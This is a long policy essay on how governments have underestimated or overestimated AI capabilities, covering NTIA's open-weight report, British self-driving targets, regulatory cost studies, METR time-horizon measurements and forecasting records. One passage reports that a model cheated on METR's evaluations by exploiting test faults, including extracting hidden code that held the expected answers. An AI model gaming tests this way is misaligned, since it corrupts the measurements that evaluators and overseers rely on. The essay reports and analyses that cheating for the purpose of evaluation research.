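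NTIA argued for waiting partly because restrictions would make advanced models harder for outsiders to study, could drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters thought the American constitution protected publication as free speech. Monitoring, NTIA argued, would give the government time to hire experts and then act against specific risks. Officials admitted that the main drawback was that proof of a danger might arrive only after someone had built or released the dangerous model.

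NTIA went further than the British by describing how the government could decide to change course. For every risk, an agency would choose indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. Once the indicators reached their thresholds, the government should consider acting, but NTIA reserved intervention for cases where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. In its example of a model that helps people make a weapon, the two indicators are how much training a person would still need and how easily they could get the materials.

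| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any response | Any response | Any response | Restrict materials, or control fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any response | Any response | Restrict models or materials | Restrict materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any response | Any response | Restrict models or materials | Do nothing |
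| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Restrict models | Restrict models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Any response" means restricting access to certain models, restricting the materials, or controlling how customers *fine-tune* closed models (train them further on the customers' own data). The example shows why a capability alone need not decide the policy. The government can leave a model unrestricted if it helps only people with doctorates and the law already controls the materials tightly, but even tight control of the materials is not enough if the model helps an average person.

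NTIA presented the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists in other agencies. It also warned that any single number would go out of date. Biden's order had defined the models of concern as those with at least "tens of billions" of parameters. Within months, Meta released an 8-billion-parameter model that beat its earlier 70-billion-parameter model on several tests.

The most useful measure NTIA proposed was the *policymaking runway*, the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that period, because nobody can remove an ability from models that people have already downloaded. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of its rival model, R1, in January 2025, which suggests the runway can be as short as about four months. NTIA had taken five months to go from its request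 for comments to its report, which imposed no restrictions.

As open models have improved, the measures that American officials have publicly taken or considered have mostly not been based on these criteria. By August 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary review of new frontier models, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that it exempted open-weight models by American companies. Reviewing closed models could still help with part of NTIA's plan, since their abilities are an early sign of what open models will be able to do. But to measure the runway, officials would have to test open models too. The White House had no plans to publish the review's framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains thresholds.

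The main concern about Chinese models has been where they come from and how their developers made them. American companies accuse Chinese developers of *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one to copy its abilities. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the US government had not put those developers on its trade blacklist. The response was narrower and included bans on government purchases, technical defences and support for American open models. None of these steps depends on what a model would enable an untrained person to do.

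Whether to restrict open-weight models remains an open question. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026), published in November on the legal website Lawfare, discusses whether a ban could work. In December, a software trade group asked lawmakers to preserve access to the models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

NTIA's description of agents went out of date in about two years, but a better forecast might not have changed its advice, because its other objections to restrictions did not depend on how capable agents were. Its plan was also meant to cope with surprises, but it depended on someone carrying it out. NTIA wrote in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, and its recommendations were not binding. The order that had commissioned the work was revoked six months later.

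## How often are such judgments wrong, and in which direction?

Most of the judgments described so far went out of date because officials had underestimated AI. Governments may usually make this mistake, or underestimates may be easier to find. To settle this, someone would have to list every judgment about AI's abilities in a large set of consultations and impact assessments, then check how many held up. If anyone has made such a count, it is not widely known. Writers on AI policy have mostly studied these judgments one at a time, often because something had already gone wrong.

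A list of known failures cannot give a failure rate, because it leaves out the judgments that held up and so has no denominator. Suppose that governments made 1,000 judgments about AI and that 100 of them failed, a true rate of 10 per cent. Researchers notice half of the failures but only one in 50 of the rest. Their collection then contains 50 failures and 18 successes, and the apparent failure rate is

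50 ÷ (50 + 18) ≈ 74 per cent.

Judgments that hold up are easy to overlook because nobody has much reason to write about them. The European Commission's broad 2021 definition of AI, which turned out to cover ChatGPT, is one of the few on record.

It is also hard to tell from such a list whether governments overestimate AI more often than they underestimate it. People notice an underestimate when a company releases a product that does what officials thought impossible. They seldom get such clear evidence of an overestimate, and nobody can refute a minister who says that AI will transform hospitals but gives no date. Britain's promise of self-driving cars could be checked because it gave a date.

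### Self-driving cars by 2021

In November 2017 the British government said it wanted fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on the country's roads by 2021. In February 2019 the Department for Transport said it was on track to meet that goal. At the end of 2021 Britain had no self-driving service of this kind, and its law still assumed that every car had a human driver.

The forecast was too hopeful about Britain, but less so about what the technology could do in at least one place. In October 2020 the American company Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. However, driving on the wide, dry streets of one suburban area is much easier than being able to drive anywhere in Britain.

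Ministers then set new dates. In August 2022 they spoke of a wider roll-out by 2025. When the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, the date was 2026 (Wood, 2024, *Self-driving vehicles expected on UK roads by 2026 following new legislation*). In 2025 the motor industry's trade body, SMMT, published reactions to a plan to allow driverless passenger services from 2026. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* gives 2027 as the year for implementing the whole Act.

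We can learn little about AI from the later delays. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, officials were still asking in 2025 for evidence on operators' licences, insurance, penalties and accident investigations. No car, however well it drove, could get full authorisation under the Act until they had settled these questions.

The analysts who assessed the Act were more careful than the ministers who announced it. They put no figure on total costs or benefits in the Department for Transport's *Regulatory framework for the safe and responsible self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* (2022), and declined to make "unfounded forecasts". They had little evidence to forecast from, and offered three very different numbers as a guide to how many companies might take legal responsibility for self-driving vehicles: 1,180, 241 and "more than 30". The Scottish Law Commission and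 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which designed the new rules, had said that nobody had previously asked them to adapt the law to circumstances that mostly "do not yet exist". The two commissions published their own draft assessment in 2021 and invited comments, but received none, which the department took partly as agreement.

The analysts still used other people's optimistic figures to explain why Britain needed the law. They cited a forecast of a £42 billion industry and an industry estimate that self-driving vehicles could prevent 3,900 road deaths by 2030. About 1,600 people a year die on British roads. If the Act takes full effect in 2027, that leaves roughly three years, or about 4,800 expected deaths. The vehicles would have to prevent four in five of them to match the estimate. The estimate also covered connected vehicles, which exchange data with their surroundings, so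 some of the benefit could come earlier. Even so, it was based on a much faster start than Britain has managed.

A more accurate forecast in 2017 would probably have changed little. Lawyers needed years to work out who is responsible when a car drives itself, and starting early because of an over-optimistic target did no obvious harm. The department also guarded against further surprises by putting only principles in the Act and leaving the details to regulations that ministers would make once they knew more. It planned to review those regulations, but not the Act.

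### Legal status for robots

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a legal status for robots "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The following year, experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter that the idea was based on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems had no legal personality.

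Parliament expected too much of the robots of its time, although it gave no date by which anyone could test that expectation. It had in mind machines that make autonomous decisions or deal with other people independently, which describes the software agents of 2026 better than any robot of 2017. Even with perfect foresight, Parliament would have had good reason to drop the plan, because the main legal objection does not depend on how capable AI is. A robot without money cannot compensate anybody, and its manufacturer could use it to avoid liability.

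### Is optimism a poor basis for rules?

In April 2023, the London research institute Chatham House published *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023), a broader complaint about official optimism. The paper reviewed national AI strategies, draft laws and technical research, and found governments repeating the same beliefs with little evidence. These included the beliefs that AI has unlimited potential to do work that normally needs human intelligence, that more data is the way to better AI, and that countries are in a race to develop it. Holland Michel called optimism and a competitive spirit "a poor basis for safety-critical regulations". On this view, scepticism often does far less harm than acting on a hopeful assumption that turns out to be wrong. For instance, a government that overestimates AI may let it replace human judgment in a job where it fails unpredictably.

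Holland Michel chose assumptions that had gone largely unchallenged and did not try to count how many were false. The paper also relies on its own judgment that AI is "inherently limited" in its capacity to replicate human intelligence and had so far imitated only narrow parts of it, in narrow tasks. That judgment was already debatable five months after ChatGPT's release, and it looks badly dated now that a general-purpose model has settled an old problem in mathematics. The paper's warning that success in digital tasks does not prove AI will work in the physical world has held up better.

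Whether overestimating AI does more harm than underestimating it also depends on what a sceptic gets wrong. Overestimating AI can expose people to systems that do not work. But British legislators underestimated chatbots when they passed the Online Safety Act, and that also left people less protected. Holland Michel's more useful advice is to keep every assumption open to challenge, including those that most people find helpful.

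### What happened to other forecasts about rules

Economists have asked a similar question about environmental and workplace rules, where official estimates can be compared with results. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) makes this comparison for 28 rules, most of them American. Agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. For the other 11, the estimate was about right or there was too little evidence to tell.

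An earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), covered 25 rules and explains the method in more detail. The researchers consulted more than 50 specialists and looked for rules with both an official forecast and a fairly detailed later study. They called a point estimate accurate if the actual cost came within 25 per cent of it. Several specialists were confident that they knew of a clear overestimate or underestimate, but the researchers looked for detailed evidence and found none, which suggests that expert memory is a risky way to collect examples.

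Unforeseen innovation explained many of the overestimates. An agency usually has to show that firms can comply, so it bases its estimate on existing technology, and firms then find something cheaper. In 1986, when analysts first estimated the cost of giving up CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial way to make the substitute HFC-134a. From 1991 most new American cars had it in their air conditioners. Analysts also expected the scrubbers that clean power-station smoke to remove 80 to 85 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, but typical scrubbers removed about 95 per cent. Sometimes analysts expected too much of a technology. They thought new smelting methods would reduce workers' exposure to lead, but these made little progress, and the only American smelter using one of them went bankrupt.

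These results suggest that officials tend to underestimate technical progress, as they did in most of the AI cases. But the comparison is loose, because a cost estimate can be too high for other reasons. Some rules cost less than expected because fewer firms complied than expected, which also meant the public benefited less. For rules made by the two main federal agencies, the estimated cost per unit of pollution removed was too low about as often as too high.

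Harrington and colleagues also suggest that some errors survive because nobody has a reason to correct them. A firm will complain if an agency underestimates its costs, but not if the agency overestimates them. Something similar could happen with AI. A developer has little reason to tell officials what its model can do if that would bring it new duties, while a company selling AI to the government has a strong reason to exaggerate what its product can do.

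The purpose of a forecast may therefore matter as much as its subject. Governments are known for underestimating the cost of their own projects. In eight American cities, for example, local officials greatly overestimated how many people would use new railways and underestimated what the railways would cost to build. The AI cases fit this pattern quite well. Governments expected too much of self-driving cars when they were promoting an industry, and too little of AI when they were explaining why a new law could wait. But this explanation is a guess based on a handful of cases.

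Later research has made economists less sure about the direction of error. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 rules made by the US Environmental Protection Agency. For nearly 70 per cent of the rules, firms complied in ways that differed substantially from what the agency had expected. Only a few of the studies could assess total costs. Fraas and colleagues regard the older evidence of overestimates as only suggestive, because the reviews relied on small and overlapping samples and included many unpublished studies. Researchers also study power stations far more than other industries, because the data are better. Officials clearly find it hard to predict how firms will respond to a rule, but decades of research have not reliably established whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate the costs.

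### The missing British reviews

Governments could produce much better evidence by carrying out the reviews they have already promised. In Britain, departments completed 72 per cent of required post-implementation reviews on time between 2016 and 2018, but fewer than 40 per cent in the two years before September 2021, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Is regulation working as intended* (2021). The pandemic was only part of the reason for the drop. Australia completes nearly all its required reviews, according to Gibson and Kenche's *Are regulations achieving their objectives* (2023). It requires them for fewer rules, and the prime minister puts pressure on ministers who are late.

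Some departments did even worse. The environment department had missed the deadline for 49 of the 56 environmental regulations it had to review, according to the Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*. The other seven were not yet due, so it had completed no reviews on time. It has since cleared almost all of its backlog. The transport department, which is responsible for self-driving cars, had 36 overdue reviews in April 2025 and had completed 26 of them by late July, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025).

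Departments complete some reviews late, so the share of rules that are eventually reviewed must be higher than the share reviewed on time. The public list does not show how much higher. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026) lists regulations with overdue or upcoming reviews but not those already reviewed, so it too lacks the total needed to calculate the share.

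The missing reviews may also differ from the completed ones. Gibson and Kenche think departments neglect reviews partly because they fear exposing past failures. If so, the completed reviews would make British rules look better than they are. A collection of newspaper stories about failed rules would make rules look worse than they are.

### Twelve judgments about AI

The table compares the documented cases, though they cannot show how often such judgments are wrong. "Too little" means that officials underestimated AI or how fast it would change or spread. The time runs from the publication of a judgment to the first clear evidence against it.

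| Judgment | Date | Officials expected | Overtaken after | Did the decision depend on it? | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: each use of AI needs its own methods | Oct 2016 | Too little | About 4 years | Hardly | Policy changed in 2023 and back in 2025 |
| European Parliament: advanced robots may need legal status | Feb 2017 | Too much | No date to test | Partly | Yes, in 2020 |
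| Britain: self-driving cars on the roads by 2021 | Nov 2017 | Too much | 4 years | Partly | Yes, repeatedly |
| European Commission: an AI system has a stated purpose | Apr 2021 | Too little | Already doubtful | Yes | Yes, before the law passed |
| European Commission: AI concerns regulators once it is on the market | Apr 2021 | Too little | About 5 years | Yes | Lawyers disagree |
| Britain: online content comes from users or websites | Mar 2022 | Too little | 8 months | Yes | Power to change it since 2026 |
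| Britain: AI cannot yet invent | Jun 2022 | Too little | About 4 years | Partly | No |
| Britain: the use of AI is in its early stages | Jun 2022 | Too little | Hard to date | Partly | Reversal proposed in 2026 |
| Britain: text and data mining is mostly research | Jun 2022 | Too little | Under 6 months | Partly | Plan dropped in 2023 |
| Britain: regulators can manage AI through its uses | Mar 2023 | Too little | Under a year | Yes | Admitted in 2024, but no law |
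| EU: 10²⁵ FLOP marks out the most advanced models | Dec 2023 | Too little | About 1 year | Yes | No |
| US: AI agents cannot do complex tasks alone | Jul 2024 | Too little | About 2 years | Hardly | No |

The table leaves out forecasts that nobody can judge yet, such as the White House's view that human-level AI was very unlikely before 2036.

Officials underestimated AI in ten of the twelve cases. The other two, on self-driving cars and robots, were included only because of a deliberate search for overestimates. Without that search, the count would be ten out of ten, and a longer search might have made it ten out of twenty. Even if the twelve were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of underestimates would be 52 to 98 per cent, so underestimates could be barely more common than overestimates. The cases are also not independent, since three come from a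 single British document of June 2022 and two from a single European Commission proposal.

The cases do show that a judgment about AI can fail within months and that important decisions sometimes depend on such judgments. In five cases, the decision clearly depended on one. Only one of those five judgments, the Commission's assumption that an AI system has a stated purpose, was fully corrected in law.

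The table would seem to show judgments failing faster in recent years even if they were not. A judgment from 2023 or 2024 can appear only if it failed within about three years, whereas one from 2016 had ten years to fail.

### A study that could measure the rate

Researchers would need to start from a complete list of documents rather than a list of failures. For Britain, they could use the spreadsheets in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Summary of published RPC opinions and statements* (2024), which cover the impact assessments and reviews it has examined. These omit many cheaper measures, as well as consultations that never led to an assessment, so researchers would have to add the government's own list of consultations and calls for evidence. They would need similar lists for the EU and the United States. They would then draw documents at random from everything published between 2016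 and 2024 that mentions AI, machine learning or automation. Papers on welfare or transport should count even if AI is not in the title.

Two people would then read each document separately and record every capability judgment, its exact wording, any date attached to it, and whether the government gave it as a reason for the decision. An implied judgment would count only if both readers found it. Both readers should finish before anyone checks what happened later, because assumptions that turned out wrong are easier to notice in hindsight.

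The researchers should also decide in advance when a judgment counts as "overtaken". The test would differ for each kind of judgment, and for forecasts they could adopt the 25 per cent margin that Harrington and colleagues used.

| Kind of judgment | Overtaken if |
|---|---|
| Limit | A documented AI system does the task under the stated conditions |
| Pace | The ability arrives more than 25 per cent sooner or later than forecast |
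| Proxy | The measure misses over a quarter of the models it should catch, or over a quarter of those it catches do not belong |
| Form | A widely used kind of AI does not fit the description |
| Uptake | Official statistics differ from the forecast by more than 25 per cent |

Vague promises would go into a separate group of untestable judgments. If most of that group were optimistic, that would help explain why most known failures are underestimates. The people applying the test should not know what the government decided.

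The study need not be very large. To estimate a rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, researchers need at most

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96 independent judgments.

Because judgments in the same document tend to be right or wrong together, the researchers would need more of them. With four judgments per document and a correlation of 0.3 between them, they would need 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many, or about 182 judgments from 46 documents.

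They could also estimate how long judgments last without waiting for every one to fail. Suppose they begin with 100 judgments, and 10 fail in the first year. Of the 90 that remain, 60 are old enough to follow through a second year, and 6 of those fail. The estimated share that lasts two years is

(1 − 10/100) × (1 − 6/60) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent.

A list of the failures alone would contain 16 judgments, none of which lasted two years.

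## Why do judgments about AI age so fast?

Much of the problem is delay. Suppose that some ability of AI doubles every *d* months, and that a rule takes *L* months to get from the evidence behind it to the day it applies. By that day the ability has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d).

If *L* is 24 months and *d* is 6 months, the factor is 2⁴, or 16. Another six months of delay would raise it to 32, and halving the delay to 12 months would cut it to 4. Many real delays are longer than two years. The EU's rules on recruitment software, for example, will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission assessed them.

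The same reasoning gives the life of a judgment about a limit. If a task is *m* times too demanding for today's AI, then AI will manage it after

d × log₂ m months.

With a doubling time of six months, a 16-fold margin lasts 24 months and a 32-fold margin lasts 30. Officials who want their judgment to last therefore gain little by assuming AI can do somewhat more.

### How fast is the doubling?

Most abilities have no unit for measuring when they have doubled. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, gets round this by measuring how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. Its researchers then give the tasks to an AI system and fit a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time a person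 needed. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the system usually finishes several times faster.

The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. The first two columns below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the third applies the formula to a two-year delay.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
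|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary based on METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a slightly newer doubling time of 129 days for the trend since 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about 50-fold in two years, though the confidence interval allows for anything from 25-fold to 130-fold. The British government published its response to its 2021 consultation on AI and patents eight months after opening it. At the 129-day rate, the horizon would nearly quadruple in that time.

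Regulators should interpret these numbers cautiously. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. The people METR times also start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would, so they take longer than someone familiar with it.

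The 50 per cent success rate is also a problem because different uses require different levels of reliability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent but only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. A hospital would care about the second number, or about a much stricter one. A criminal might be content with the first, because five attempts at even odds would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. In practice they are not independent, so a criminal would gain less from retrying. When METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third.

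### What officials can see

People who answer a consultation mostly know the AI products they can buy, and those products change quickly. On Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, GPT-4 held first place for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. The patent consultation was open for ten weeks. If a consultation that long were held today, the best model a respondent could describe might be overtaken before officials had read the answers.

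Developers also have stronger models that respondents have never used. According to Metavert, METR estimated in a report covering February and March 2026 that the best public models had an 80 per cent horizon of about 1.5 hours, and that companies' internal models were probably at 3 to 4 hours. The gap is 1 to 1.4 doublings, or four to six months at the latest rate. Officials who rely on public products should add those months to *L*.

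Outsiders who see unreleased models cannot always tell the public promptly. On 23 September 2026, METR (2026) recorded its judgment that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, but it did not publish its observations until 9 November. METR also had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks that autumn to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers, is a serious one, but a ministry that reads the published version must take the conclusions largely on trust.

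### What tests miss

Officials could test models instead of asking for opinions, but the results would also depend on the instructions and tools that the testers supply. When METR moved its tasks from one piece of testing software to another, GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Most of the changes in the five models' estimates were within the margin of error, and two estimates rose. But the drop in average scores was statistically significant for GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3, and METR thinks the old software had drawn slightly better work from them. A model may therefore score poorly only because the testers did not know how to get better work from it.

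The number of attempts and the tools that a test allows can even hide a change of pace. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three measures at around the time when developers introduced reasoning models, but not on a fourth. Epoch AI suggests one possible explanation: the fourth measure came from a test that allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training models for those conditions.

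Tests also stop measuring progress once models approach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 99.9 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. A better model could hardly score higher, so an official who plotted the results would see progress stop even if models kept improving. METR's tasks are nearly at the same limit. Only 5 of the 228 take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Its data on how long people take is also limited, since it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

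A newer difficulty is that models can cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

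METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 19 months of progress at the latest doubling time. An evaluator's scoring decision can therefore change the result by almost as much as a two-year delay in making a rule. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

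METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks can measure higher levels of ability, but they take more time to write and to try out on people, so the testers' delay grows as models become more capable.

### How experts' forecasts have fared

The largest direct comparison of forecasts with results comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants could revise their forecasts after debating them in teams. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports the early results. On four questions about AI, three on standard tests and one on mathematics, superforecasters gave the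 actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts in the field gave them 24.6 per cent. The mathematics question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the people with the best general record did worse. But the sample is only four questions, all about tests with clear answers, the kind of work at which AI has improved most.

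Even specialists who know about this bias can fall into it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of 2026. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours. The forecaster raised the central guess to 24 in case progress had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. By February, METR's estimate for the leading model was already around 12 hours, and by April its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was about 17, with a range of 8.5 to 55. The forecast may never be properly scored, because the final horizon is too long for METR's original tasks to measure.

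Forecasts made in 2026 disagree by decades. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In November, the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

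The six months between the two polls explain little of this gap, and the AI Futures Project's milestone is, if anything, harder to reach. The groups disagree mostly about whether AI will soon automate its own development, and past forecasts don't give much guidance on that. The tournament's results are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not by 20 years. The spread is itself a hazard for governments, because an official can find a respected forecast to support almost any timetable.

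### Why extending the line also fails

Someone who distrusts experts can extend a measured trend instead. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that show how abruptly a trend can break. They concern *pretraining loss*, a language model's error in predicting text after only the first stage of training. For each token in a passage, let *p* be the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Then

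loss = average of −ln p,

so perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. OpenAI measured 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on one fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. An analyst who extended the old line in January 2026 would have relied on over three years of steady data, and the forecast would have begun to fail the next month.

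It might be just as wrong to extend the new line. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once with computing power to spare. If so, the steep fall is partly catching up and should ease. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the line's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

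A trend can also hold and still mislead, because it tracks the wrong thing. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During those years OpenAI made its models far more capable through later stages of training, which loss does not capture. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. An official who watched only loss would have thought that AI was not improving from 2023 to 2025.

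In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, with loss breaking from its trend while two broad indices of capability did not. METR's researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Individual companies can speed up at different times, too. Using its own version of Epoch AI's index, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). For all developers together, the figure was 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. In a recent post on a LessWrong thread from 2024, the blogger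 nostalgebraist says that OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company began training them to reason on a large scale, and that Anthropic may simply have made the same change a year later. Progress could keep accelerating if METR is right, whereas nostalgebraist's explanation implies that each company speeds up once and then improves at a faster but steady rate. It is not yet clear from the published data which explanation is right.

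### Who gains from a wrong estimate?

Many of the people who know most about AI have a stake in what governments believe about it. Developers face pressure both to exaggerate what their models can do and to play it down.

In *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that AI companies exaggerate. They say that the summer's hacking incidents owed more to poor security than to brilliant models, that the mathematical results were less original than they looked, and that calling a model "rogue" shifts the blame from a company to its product. The last point is a useful warning for anyone drafting liability rules. Their doubts about mathematics are already out of date, because AI has since settled problems that had been open for decades.

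Anthropic's statements in August are an example of pressure in the other direction. The company wrote in its public report that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but readers would hardly have guessed how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

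Companies sometimes disclose information they have reason to keep secret. OpenAI published its loss figures even though competitors could use them to see where it stood. The disclosure also helped OpenAI promote a plan for common limits based on that measure, but the data were still valuable.

Opponents of regulation can use either error, arguing that AI is too limited to need a law or so powerful that no country can risk falling behind. The British government has used versions of both arguments. Campaigners for stricter rules are tempted to treat every striking test result as a forecast of disaster. Officials have little to gain from evidence that arrives late, since it means more work and delays the law. A ministry can check for some of this bias by comparing what a company tells it with what that company tells investors.

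### Ability in the laboratory and at work

The case against hurrying is that AI often does much worse at work than in tests. METR asked software maintainers to judge AI agents' code that had passed automatic tests, and they would have rejected about half of it, according to METR's *Notes*. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

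METR's newer tests are consistent with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this is harder for work such as choosing a research question, where success is hard to define or takes years to appear.

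Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam finds that, at 80 per cent success, time horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long as those seen inside the two companies. The comparison is rough, because Naam converts scores on one index into time horizons well beyond what METR can measure reliably. But even a much smaller gap would matter to an official estimating costs or job losses.

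The formula for the life of a limit puts the gap in perspective. If performance at work grows as fast as performance in tests, a 33-fold gap closes in

129 × log₂ 33 ≈ 650 days,

and a 41-fold gap in about 690. Either is a little less than the two years in the opening example. A benchmark result that exaggerates what AI can do in offices today may therefore describe it fairly well when a new rule takes effect. Naam would object that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months of data from one company cannot settle the matter, but if Naam is right, the lag is longer than two years and officials have more time.

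How much that time helps depends on the harm. Thousands of firms would have to trust and adopt AI before it caused mass unemployment, so a labour ministry can reasonably track its use at work. But a determined person needs only one capable model to get help building a weapon. Britain's survey found that 25 per cent of businesses were using AI at the end of 2025. That figure is a sensible starting point for a labour ministry, but it is almost no use for judging the weapons risk.

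## What can make a government reopen a decision?

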